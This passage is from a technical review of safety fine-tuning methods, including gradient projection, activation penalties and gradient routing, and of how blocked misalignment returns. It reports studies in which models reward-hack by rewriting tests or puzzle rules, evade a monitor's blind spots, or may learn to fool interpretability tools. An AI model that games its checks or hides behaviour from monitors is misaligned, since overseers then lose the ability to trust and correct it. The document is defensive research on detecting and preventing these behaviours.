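| Safety fine-tuning, then DPO, with OGPSA | 63.6 | 97.1 | 3.0 | 64.0 |

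During fine-tuning, OGPSA prevented most of the loss in instruction following, but refusals fell by 6.6 points and resistance to jailbreaks by 3.1. The two-stage results on Qwen were even better. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, two-stage training with OGPSA lowered refusals of toxic requests from 59.4 to 45.8 and raised instruction following from 43.3 to 57.7, still well below the original model's 67.3.

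The paper's overall score exaggerates the benefit. It averages the percentage change on ten benchmarks, so one with very low scores can dominate. For Qwen after fine-tuning, OGPSA raises this average from 33.9% to 39.1%, but only because its score on short factual questions rises from 0.79 to 3.61. Without that benchmark, ordinary safety fine-tuning would lead by about 46% to 42%, because the average also gives a lot of weight to refusals of toxic requests. The individual scores are a better guide, and they show a trade-off that most developers would probably accept.

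Mixing in general data did badly, but the researchers used equal amounts of general and safety data (10,000 examples each), and a smaller share of general data might have worked better. OGPSA was clearly faster than the mixture, taking 2 hours and 56 minutes compared with 4 hours and 5 minutes. Plain safety fine-tuning took 1 hour and 49 minutes.

The DPO experiments suggest that each skill needs its own direction. A direction from helpful answers alone left the factual score at 1.94, while one from truthful answers alone brought it to 3.17. Using both gave 3.35 and the best instruction following of these versions. But in the fine-tuning experiments, the truthfulness direction alone did about as well as both together, with a factual score of 3.70 and an instruction-following score of 62.9.

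The researchers also replaced the reference data with 200 math problems. This raised the factual score from 0.79 to 3.44, almost as much as the truthfulness data did, although the problems contain none of the facts being tested. The protected direction may therefore represent something general, such as answering a question instead of refusing it. Nadaf also found that updates on very different texts share a large component.

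**How long the directions last.** OGPSA recomputes its directions every 30 steps in fine-tuning and every 5 in DPO. When the researchers computed them only once, at the start, the factual score was 1.02 after fine-tuning and 1.50 after DPO, close to the scores without protection (0.79 and 1.57). The initial gradient evidently went out of date quickly. GRASP also keeps its directions fixed, but it takes them from the total weight change over a full training run, which may make them last longer.

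### Keeping only the trusted directions

SafeGrad and OGPSA allow every change except those along a few protected directions. Deng and colleagues' method against reward hacking, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), is stricter and allows only changes that resemble trusted training.

TDGA first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples. It computes the singular value decomposition of each matrix's weight change and keeps the K leading output directions as the columns of U. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient G with

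G′ = UΛUᵀG

where Λ is a diagonal matrix. Its ith entry is the ith singular value divided by the sum of the first K, so the strongest clean directions get the most weight.

With K = 1, Λ is 1 and the rule is an ordinary projection onto one direction. With larger K, the rule also shrinks what it keeps. For example, five equal singular values would each get a weight of 1/5. Adam would cancel a uniform reduction like this, but plain gradient descent would take steps a fifth as long.

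Deng and colleagues tested TDGA in their mathematics experiment, which trained Qwen2.5 3B on 24,379 problems with an exploitable flaw. The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the flaw. Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much.

| Training | Peak | After 1 pass | After 2 passes |
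|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

More directions let the model learn more, but they also give it more ways to learn the exploit. K = 10 had the highest peak. With K = 1, the training reward didn't reach the level that indicates hacking within 400 steps, whereas the K = 5 and K = 10 runs stayed free of hacking only until about step 200.

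The final column is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Each step apparently used 2,048 answers, eight per problem, so one pass takes about 95 steps. Two passes would end near step 190, just before hacking began in the K = 5 and K = 10 runs. TDGA delayed the exploit, and the score of 0.529 was measured during that delay.

The true reward under TDGA also changed little between the first and second passes, so the constraint may have prevented hacking mainly by slowing all learning. A run restricted to K random output directions, or one with a lower learning rate, would test this. The starting model's true reward would show how much of the 0.529 came from training.

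Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a softer version of the same idea to safety. They get their trusted direction d by subtracting the weights of a base model from those of the chat model that its developer trained to be safe. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the weight change from fine-tuning, and C projects onto the alignment direction. The penalty discourages changes outside that direction without forbidding them.

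Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On Llama 2 7B, the average share of harmful answers across four tasks fell from 35.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.9%, while the average task score rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. On news classification, harmful answers fell in all four models tested. Accuracy on that task rose by two points in Llama 3 8B, hardly changed in Llama 2, and fell by about two points in Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

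Their explanation is that a model stays safe when its weights move along d and quickly becomes unsafe when they move perpendicular to it. In three models, the weights could move 13 to 67 times as far along d as along a direction learned from harmful data before safety failed. This shows that the harmful direction was dangerous, but not that perpendicular directions generally are. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to d, including those needed for a harmless task.

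It is also unclear whether the method depends on d. If C keeps only one dimension of each matrix, the penalty applies to almost every possible change and works much like a general penalty for moving away from the original weights, which might protect refusals by itself. Yang and colleagues tried penalizing changes along d instead, and this didn't reduce harmful answers. But if C keeps only one dimension, that penalty restricts only one dimension per matrix, so it would have had little effect whatever d represented. A fairer control would penalize all changes outside a random direction.

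They also tried a version for developers who don't have the base model. It penalizes changes along a harmful direction learned from harmful data. Averaged over five dataset sizes, this version reduced harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the main version, which restricts almost all other changes, reduced them to 3.2%.

### Holding an activation in place

ProCon, from Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, constrains activations during training. At each layer, the refusal direction r is the average activation on malicious instructions minus the average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1. ProCon records the component r·x₀ for every word or word fragment in the training answers before fine-tuning begins. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

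α Σ |r·x − r·x₀|

where x is the current activation and the sum runs over layers and words.

ProCon keeps this component near its original value, so it preserves what the model already represents, as gradient projection does. Unlike gradient projection, it responds to a change in the activation regardless of which weights caused it. Activation ablation would set the component to zero, which would remove the refusals that ProCon is meant to protect.

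Du and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary conversations, all harmless. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on 500 reasoning questions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
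| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty first, then none | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Strong penalty first, with safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

In the second row, training on harmless data made the models far easier to attack. SafeGrad's projection would rarely act in this case, because Yi and colleagues found no gradient conflict on such data. The KL loss might still help, since it penalizes any change in the model's responses to the safety examples.

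Keeping a strong penalty throughout training reduced attack success further but lowered task accuracy. Applying the strong penalty early and then training normally worked better because the refusal direction moves most in the first pass through the data. Extra training doesn't explain the result, since safety got worse and task accuracy didn't improve when Du and colleagues extended ordinary fine-tuning to the same length.

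The number of constrained layers also mattered. On Llama 2, the attack success rate was 48.3% with a light penalty on the last layer alone and 28.8% with the penalty on all layers. Adding 1,000 safety examples without any penalty gave a rate of 35.3%, and combining them with the early penalty gave 12.9%, so the two measures complement each other. However, the tests used only malicious requests, so a model that had also started refusing harmless ones would have scored just as well on safety.

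*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) offers a reason why harmless data damages safety. Large early training phases shape a model much more than later safety training does, so further fine-tuning tends to move it back toward its earlier state. The study defines a "reversion direction" from the model's training history and compares it with how the activations change during fine-tuning. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, though that is an easy baseline to beat.

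Blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered the rate of harmful behavior from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. It also changed the final cosine from 0.65 to −0.21. Only preventing movement along the direction would have left the cosine near zero, so the model had moved somewhat the opposite way. Part of the safety gain may come from this overshoot. The study presents the direction as one cause of early reversion in its setup and doesn't claim it is the only direction that matters for safety.

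### How overlap and rank determine the cost

Protecting one output while training another takes little correction when their gradients barely overlap. Let a be the gradient of the output that training should change and b the gradient of the output it should preserve. Both have length 1, and their cosine is c. The shortest update that raises the first output by 1 is a itself, which also changes the second output by c. More generally, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved that in least-squares training, the overlap between the two sets of gradients gives a lower limit on how much fine-tuning must change behavior outside its training data.

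Projection avoids this side effect by using only a − cb, which has length √(1 − c²). Raising the first output by 1 then takes an update of length 1/√(1 − c²). If training instead follows the projected gradient at the usual learning rate, it makes 1 − c² times the normal progress on the first output.

| Overlap c | Progress per step, relative to no projection | Length of update needed |
|---|---|---|
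| 0.16 | 97% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 |
| 1 | 0% | impossible |

At the overlaps that Yi and colleagues measured, projection makes the update almost no longer. At an overlap of 0.99, training can still reach its goal, but the update is seven times as long. Protection also becomes less reliable, because the error in a first-order approximation grows roughly with the square of the update's length, here by a factor of about 50.

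With several orthogonal protected directions, the fraction of task progress that remains is 1 minus the sum of the squared cosines between the task gradient and each direction. Adding a direction reduces progress unless it is orthogonal to the task gradient, in which case progress is unchanged. This is why protecting two directions in OGPSA can have little effect on task learning in a model with billions of weights. GRASP's small loss of coding skill is consistent with this.

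Rank has the opposite effect in TDGA, which updates the model only along the directions it keeps. For a matrix with 2,048 outputs, K = 1 keeps one output direction and blocks the other 2,047. This does little harm to learning only if the direction that the task needs can be found from the clean examples. A skill that appears late in reinforcement learning, such as a new way to solve problems, might be outside the trusted subspace, and TDGA would then block it along with the exploit.

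No choice of rank helps when the new task requires changing the protected behavior. For example, suppose safety training should make a model refuse certain chemistry questions, but the reference data contains detailed answers to similar ones. The safety and reference gradients would point in nearly opposite directions, and projection would remove most of the safety update. The developer would have to remove those examples from the reference data or accept a change in how the model answers chemistry questions.

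Published results may also understate how much projection reduces task performance, because many of the tests use easy tasks. For sentiment and news classification, a capable model needs to learn little more than the answer format. Du and colleagues found that methods that do well on such data can perform much worse on reasoning. With one of these methods, which freezes the layers most important for safety, Llama 2 reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 47.4% of attacks still succeeded. A developer can estimate the loss for a particular task by measuring the overlap on a few batches, but should repeat the measurement during training, since OGPSA's directions went out of date so quickly.

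## How a blocked behavior returns, and diverting it instead

After a direction is blocked, gradient descent will still strengthen any other weights that produce the unwanted behavior if that behavior helps the model fit its training data. The block can fail because redundant features carry the same information along another direction, or because the directions involved in the behavior shift as training updates the weights.

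### A second copy of the feature

Suppose the two-weight model has a second copy of the unwanted feature, so that it predicts

ŷ = w_t·t + w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are always equal. Every training example has t = s₁ = s₂ = 1 and a target of 2, and all three weights start at zero.

In ordinary training, the three gradient entries are equal at every step, so each weight ends at 2/3. An input with the unwanted feature but not the task then gets an output of 4/3. If gradient projection holds w₁ at zero, the other two weights end at 1 each, and the output on the unwanted feature alone falls only to 1. Ablating s₁ from the activations during training gives the same result. Only blocking both copies brings the output to zero, and w_t then rises to 2.

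If k of n copies are blocked, the output on the unwanted feature alone is 2(n − k)/(n − k + 1). For ten copies, it is 1.82 with none blocked, 1.8 with one blocked, and still 1 with nine blocked. The training loss reaches zero in every case, so it can't be used to detect that the block has failed.

Weak copies do less harm, at least at first. If s₂ is only 0.1 when s₁ is 1, the gradient on w₂ is a tenth as large, and each change in w₂ has a tenth of the effect. With w₁ blocked, the weak copy ends up contributing only 0.02 of the target of 2, because t supplies the rest before w₂ has grown much.

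This protection disappears when the task feature can't fit the data alone. Suppose half the examples have the trait and a target of 2, while the other half lack it and have a target of 1. The task feature is present in all of them, so without the trait the model can do no better than predict 1.5 everywhere. The remaining error raises w₂ until it reaches 10, where the weak copy has the same effect on the output as the blocked one would have had. Under plain gradient descent this takes roughly 80 times as many steps as learning through the strong copy, so the block would appear to have worked if tested after a short run.

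Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw this pattern when they projected a labeled direction out of the gradient. The method worked after one pass through the data but mostly failed after two.

### How curvature moves the weights into sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe another way for a behavior to return. They wanted to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals even when the fine-tuning gradient seems unrelated to safety.

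They measure safety by the log-probability that the model assigns to safe answers, and assume that the original weights are optimal for it. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of safety is then about

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the gradients of the log-probabilities. Directions with large eigenvalues of F are the sensitive ones, where a small change does a lot of damage. The argument has three conditions:

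- The large eigenvalues of F belong to a small subspace.
- The fine-tuning gradient g is almost orthogonal to that subspace at the start.
- The vector Hg has a substantial component in the subspace, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

The vector Hg matters because it is the acceleration of the weights. If training follows dθ/dt = −g, differentiating once more gives −H(dθ/dt) = Hg. For a short training time t, the weight change is therefore

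Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so the movement there comes from the second term and grows as t². The safety loss is quadratic in that movement, so the loss grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

For example, let the fine-tuning loss be −a − ab for two weights that start at zero. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training changes only a at first. The gradient for b is −a, so b starts to grow once a does. At training time t, the weights are approximately (t, t²/2), and a safety loss of ½b² is about t⁴/8.

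### Which projection methods the argument reaches

The theorem describes training without projection, so it applies to methods that check only the initial gradient, such as GradShield, which screens examples using the model from before fine-tuning. It does not apply to GRASP or other methods that project every gradient. In the example, removing the gradient entry for b at each step keeps b at zero, no matter how the loss curves. Springer and colleagues write that projection gives only temporary protection, but they neither prove this for a method that projects at every step nor test one.

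A fixed projection can fail because the sensitive direction can rotate. Suppose the safety loss is ½(b − a²/2)² instead. The sensitive direction at the start is still b, but the safe weights now lie along the curve b = a²/2, so holding b at zero takes the model off that curve as a changes. The table gives the safety loss for both cases after a short training time t.

| Training | Safety loss ½b² | Safety loss ½(b − a²/2)² |
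|---|---|---|
| No projection | t⁴/8 | t⁸/128 |
| Initial sensitive direction projected out at every step | 0 | t⁴/8 |
| Sensitive direction recomputed before every step | 0 | 0 |

With the curved safety loss, the fixed projection causes the fourth-power damage that it prevents with the other loss. Recomputing the direction prevents this damage with both losses, provided the steps are small. Recomputing it less often gives part of the benefit. If a developer computes it at n evenly spaced points in the run, the distance from the safe curve falls by a factor of n and the safety loss by a factor of n², so ten computations would remove about 99% of the damage. This fits the results of OGPSA, which lost most of its protection when it computed its directions only once.

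Recomputation requires a differentiable measure of the behavior. GRASP has none, so updating its directions would probably mean running another unprotected fine-tune from the current weights. Recomputation also finds only the features that affect the measured behavior on the chosen prompts, so a redundant copy that is active elsewhere could still grow.

The curved example also contradicts the fourth-power law. It satisfies all three conditions, yet without projection the safety loss grows only as t⁸, because training happens to follow the safe curve. The proof misses this case because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. An appendix allows the sensitive subspace to rotate, but the correction for rotation grows as t², as the drift does, so the result holds only if the drift is large enough to outweigh the correction. Curvature can damage safety in the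 way the paper describes, but the three conditions don't make the damage inevitable.

The experiments don't test the growth rate. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each final weight change overlapped with an estimate of F. Larger overlap generally went with more harmful answers after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA. They didn't estimate Hg because it required too much computation. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't always make a model more harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or math problems. Full fine-tuning raised the score to 1.77 on the summaries and 1.38 on the math problems.

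There is better evidence that an initial check of the gradient is not enough. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety did about as much damage as randomly chosen ones.

They also found that the sensitivity of the weights changed during fine-tuning. In one matrix of the last layer, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a science-question task. This increase could mean that the same direction became more sensitive, in which case the original projection would still cover it, so the result doesn't show that a fixed subspace becomes outdated.

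### When other features take over

The most detailed study of a blocked behavior returning in a language model is *BLOCK-EM*. Its method doesn't project gradients. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever certain features move further toward misalignment than they were in the original model:

λ[Σ max(0, z_i − z_i⁰)² + Σ max(0, z_j⁰ − z_j)²]

The first sum covers features that increase with misalignment, and the second covers features that decrease. Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero as long as no feature in the first sum rises above its z⁰ and no feature in the second falls below its z⁰.

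To choose the features, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a copy they had fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32, and took the 500 features whose average activation had changed most. They then steered both models along these features and kept 20 that could make the original model misaligned and the misaligned model safer without producing too much incoherent text.

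Training for one pass on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A penalty of λ = 1,000 lowered this to 21%, and λ = 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, lowering misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any increase in incoherence.

Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained on other kinds of bad advice and on vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six datasets, and adherence to the intended narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalizing 20 random features instead had no effect.

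Longer training brought the misalignment back. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty had stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again. The researchers considered three explanations: the features might have changed meaning, the layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves, or other features at layer 20 might have produced it instead.

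The features showed little sign of having changed. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately, although it could have done so even if some features had come to represent something different.

The later layers were neither necessary nor sufficient for misalignment to return. It also came back when those layers were frozen. The researchers ran the misaligned model but replaced its layer-20 activation, at every word or word fragment it generated, with the original model's activation on the same text. This eliminated misalignment without making the answers incoherent. The layers after layer 20 still had their trained weights, so the misalignment must have depended on the activations they received.

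Replacing a whole activation can't show which directions carried the misalignment, so the researchers repeated their search on the misaligned model and found 20 promising features at layer 20. Steering along these was, on average, about 60% as effective as steering along the original set. A larger set of 100 features, drawn from searches on both misaligned models, kept misalignment lower during extended training.

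These results suggest that redundant features took over, as in the model with two copies. But the last experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because it changed both the number of features and their source. In the researchers' other tests, larger sets usually reduced misalignment more, and the source made little difference for sets of the same size. A set of 100 features drawn only from the first misaligned model would have been a fairer comparison.

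The blocked behavior's return under BLOCK-EM doesn't show that GRASP would fail in the same way, because BLOCK-EM's penalty restrains only 20 features at one layer, while GRASP restricts every trained matrix.

### Does a model always find a way around the projection?

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, expects gradient projection to fail in general. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) gives the example of a model trained on math solutions written in pirate-speak. The model gets better at math but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

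Goodfire breaks this update into parts using a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, it takes the inner product of the feature's direction with the gradient in the residual stream, multiplies this by the feature's activation, and averages over the text. The result estimates which features the example would strengthen. According to the essay, removing the pirate features from the gradient while keeping the math fails because "the model routes around the projection". A footnote makes the general claim that if the data require a concept, the model will eventually find another way to express it.

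The essay describes no experiment that supports this claim. But the failure of the labeled direction in the insecure-code experiment supports it, and BLOCK-EM supports it indirectly. The main evidence against it is that GRASP's misalignment was still zero after three passes through the data.

These results may be compatible, because the pirate data require the unwanted behavior and insecure code doesn't. Every target answer is in pirate-speak, so error remains until the model learns to write that way, however good it gets at math. A malicious persona may make insecure code easier to predict, but the model can also learn the vulnerabilities directly, which leaves little error to push the persona into other directions. In the model with redundant features, insecure code corresponds to data that t can fit alone, and the pirate data to data that it can't.

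However, three passes through the data isn't very long, so GRASP's result doesn't rule out the behavior returning later. A much more direct test of the claim would be to train with GRASP on the pirate data, continue well past the point where the model first learns the math, and measure how often it uses pirate-speak on unrelated questions.

### The dispute over training with interpretability tools

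Some critics have a broader objection to Goodfire's plans. If developers train a model to score well on an interpretability tool, the model may learn to do the same bad things in a form that the tool can't detect. The developers would then have failed to fix the model and lost a way of checking it.

Penalizing a model for what a tool detects creates a new gradient, which can directly strengthen ways of fooling the tool. Projection, by contrast, only removes part of the existing gradient. A commenter in the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* replies that this difference would matter only if developers could interpret every component correctly, because otherwise the training pressure moves into components they don't understand.

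The redundant-copy example supports the commenter's point. Projection adds no incentive to hide s₁, yet blocking s₁ raises the weight on s₂ from 2/3 to 1. A developer who watched only s₁ would see nothing wrong. However, the total unwanted output falls from 4/3 to 1, so a partial block can reduce a behavior while making the rest harder to detect.

One of Goodfire's two replies to these concerns comes from its work on hallucinations, in which a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. Goodfire reports that this kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the model could still learn to write text that misleads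 the frozen copy. The method also uses the probe as a reward, so its success is little evidence of whether gradient projection lasts.

The other reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Fast tools such as sparse autoencoders would guide training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. Goodfire acknowledges that this works only to the extent that the tools are independent. Many of them rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so they could all miss a representation that violates those assumptions.

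*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues more modestly that such methods could help with safety and that researchers should find out whether they do, without assuming that developers should apply them to their most advanced models. That seems right for gradient projection, since small experiments can settle much of the disagreement about when it fails.

### Gradient routing

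A developer can also let the model learn the unwanted behavior in one set of weights, then delete those weights after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced this method. In a typical setup, examples with the unwanted behavior update only the removable weights, while other examples update the whole model.

Gradient projection leaves part of the training error in place, and that error can strengthen other features. Under gradient routing, the removable weights can reduce the error, which puts less pressure on the weights the developer keeps.

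Diverting a behavior into a removable part of the model can help even with unwanted examples that nobody has labeled. *Gradient Routing* explains this by a process called absorption. The labeled examples create features in the removable part that also help predict similar unlabeled examples. This reduces the error on the unlabeled examples, so training pushes the rest of the model less strongly to learn the same features.

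For example, suppose a retained weight and a removable weight both respond to an unwanted feature, both start near zero, and their sum should reach 1. Half the examples are labeled and update only the removable weight, while the rest update both. The removable weight learns twice as fast, so it ends near 2/3 and the retained weight near 1/3. Deleting the removable weight then leaves a third of the behavior, compared with half without labels.

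Absorption is stronger when each path through the network is a product of two weights, as in LoRA. The gradient of each weight is then proportional to the other one, so the path with larger weights grows faster. If all four weights start at 0.1, the same labels leave only about 0.095 of the behavior in the retained path. If the labeled examples come first, the removable path can learn the behavior completely before the unlabeled ones arrive, leaving the retained path nothing to learn.

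Shilov and colleagues found that gradient routing still worked when 40% to 50% of the labels for the unwanted data were missing. But the method is sensitive to other choices, including which data to route, where to send it and how strongly to mask the gradients.

### Routing around a monitor's blind spots

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to reward hacking. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to each layer of a frozen model. Answers that a monitor flags as hacks update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient, and all other answers update both adapters. To keep Adam from canceling this doubling, GRAFT uses much the same fix that Hu and colleagues proposed for projection.

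The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for a hack the monitor misses. GRAFT also trains the model with the forget adapter switched off, usually on a separate set of problems without loopholes, so that the retained part learns to work without it.

GRAFT was tested on Qwen3-8B using arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a program containing its answer together with a test for that answer, and it could cheat by changing the test or the puzzle. The monitor caught only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes.

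Ordinary training led to this kind of cheating on most puzzles. With a penalty for flagged answers instead of routing, the model stopped cheating this way, but on about 26% of puzzles it removed the rule against using a number twice. The monitor couldn't detect this, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model was honest. With GRAFT, the full model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of puzzles, but after Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the puzzles without loopholes, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

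Deleting an adapter doesn't explain this result. When both adapters learned from every answer, the model still cheated on roughly 22% of puzzles after one adapter was deleted.

However, the puzzle experiment provides little evidence about absorption. Undetectable hacks never became common during training, apparently because the model was already earning its reward through the detectable hack. The retained weights were therefore trained on few undetected hacks.

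A second experiment avoids this problem by using a fixed dataset. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of those were labeled. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks. A model made by training both adapters on everything and then deleting one cheated on about 80%.

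GRAFT therefore kept the model from learning to cheat and also removed a tendency that the original model already had. Gradient projection is supposed to leave such tendencies alone. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction to cheat may not be desirable, because the model is disobeying the user. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Ward and colleagues also trained only one model per method.

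It isn't clear why the unlabeled hacks had so little effect on the retained weights. The reason may be absorption, or the forget adapter may have already made those hacks likely, so they produced small updates everywhere. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak because gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters in exploratory tests.

GRAFT can also fail if the full model starts hacking on every attempt, because it then produces no honest answers to learn from. Honest answers update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can also delete part of the intended skill. And if the forget adapter learns something too specific to the detected hacks, the retained weights will learn the undetected ones.

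A dataset of insecure code would be especially difficult for gradient routing. Every example contains the unwanted trait, so all of them would go to the removable adapter, and deleting that adapter would also remove the coding skill. The developer would need some way other than labeling examples to decide what each adapter learns.

### Initialization instead of labels

The researcher who tested hacking vectors as classifiers on Qwen3-4B tried such an alternative. Because the vectors were too imprecise to sort individual solutions, the researcher used one to initialize two LoRA adapters with opposite signs of the direction from honest to cheating solutions. The researcher hoped that cheating would be easier to learn in one adapter and would therefore collect there without labels.

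After 30 steps of reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 52.9% of test problems with both adapters active. Returning the cheating adapter to its initial state lowered this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of the problems without cheating. Cheating solutions from another model had made the earlier routing results misleading, but this experiment didn't include them.

The control makes it doubtful that the direction was responsible for the reduction in cheating. When the researcher reversed the signs, the final model cheated on 22% of problems and solved 15%. With only 32 test problems, the difference in cheating is less than one problem. Most of the reduction may have come from undoing half of the training, whichever half it was. The researcher could test whether the hacking vector contributes anything by starting the adapters from an unrelated direction, such as the one for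 vampires and werewolves, and using a larger test set.

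## Testing whether the behavior is gone or hidden

After a blocked training run, a low rate of bad answers doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the behavior. The behavior may have moved to directions that the block missed, or it may appear only with certain prompts. A damaged model can also give few bad answers. A developer can first confirm that training without the block produces the behavior, then check for each of these problems in order.

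### Start with an ordinary fine-tune and a random control

The first run should use the same data without any block. If that run doesn't clearly produce the behavior, a low rate in the blocked run means little. Nadaf decided in advance to stop the project unless a published misaligned model gave misaligned answers at least 15% of the time with the chosen questions and judge. The model did so 24% of the time.

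In another of Nadaf's setups, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The models trained with the harmless framing should have given fewer misaligned answers, so a drop in misalignment in this setup would be poor evidence that a method had blocked a malicious persona.

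The second run should block random directions of the same rank in the same matrices. When Nadaf blocked the weight directions shared by three misaligned models, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones fell by 0.54. Blocking random directions lowered it by 0.15, so more than a quarter of the effect may have come from constraining training, regardless of which directions were blocked. If random directions work about as well as the chosen ones, the test gives no evidence that the choice of directions matters. The developer should try several random draws, and also some directions that training uses heavily.

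### Keep training past the planned end

A block may only delay the behavior, as happened with the labeled direction in the insecure-code experiment and with BLOCK-EM. The developer should train for at least twice the planned number of passes and test regularly. If the bad-answer rate keeps rising after the skill score levels off, the block has clearly failed.

The model should also go through further training without the block, because customers may fine-tune it again. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They made models misaligned, corrected them, and then fine-tuned them again on either the data that had caused the problem or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Corrections made by ordinary training on good answers often wore off easily.

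The natural comparison for a model trained with gradient projection is the original model. The developer can fine-tune both on small amounts of the bad data, without the projection. If the projected model becomes misaligned sooner, the earlier run probably taught it part of the behavior. If it takes longer, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that already fits the data has less left to learn from it.

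### Search for the direction again

The developer should then repeat the original search on the finished model. For GRASP, this means computing the singular value decomposition of the new weight change, deleting its leading component, and measuring the behavior and the skill again. The old direction should be absent from the weight change except for leakage through the optimizer, so its absence is not evidence of success. A new direction that controls the behavior would show that the behavior has moved. Finding no such direction is weaker evidence that the behavior is gone, since a nonlinear probe might detect what a linear search misses.

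Nadaf's attempts to edit the persona out of finished weights show how hard such results are to interpret. One edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of the three models trained on bad advice. Fine-tuning had raised M by about 30 in each model, and the subtraction lowered it by at most 0.15. Another edit removed a misalignment direction from the original model, after subtracting the part it shared with portraying villains. This edit lowered M by 0.23 and a similar score for portraying bad characters by 0.46, so it didn't target misalignment selectively.

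Nadaf also tested whether the third edit removed the behavior or only suppressed it. Nadaf again started with the original model, which had never been trained on bad data, and projected the persona subspace out of the two matrices that write into the residual stream at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf then injected the leading persona direction into the activations at those layers. A dose of 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation. Nadaf reasoned that if the edit had removed the behavior, bringing it back would take a larger dose.

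| Model and injected direction | Average rise in M per unit of dose | Lowest tested dose that raised M by more than 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, persona direction found again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, random direction | 1.1 | not reached |

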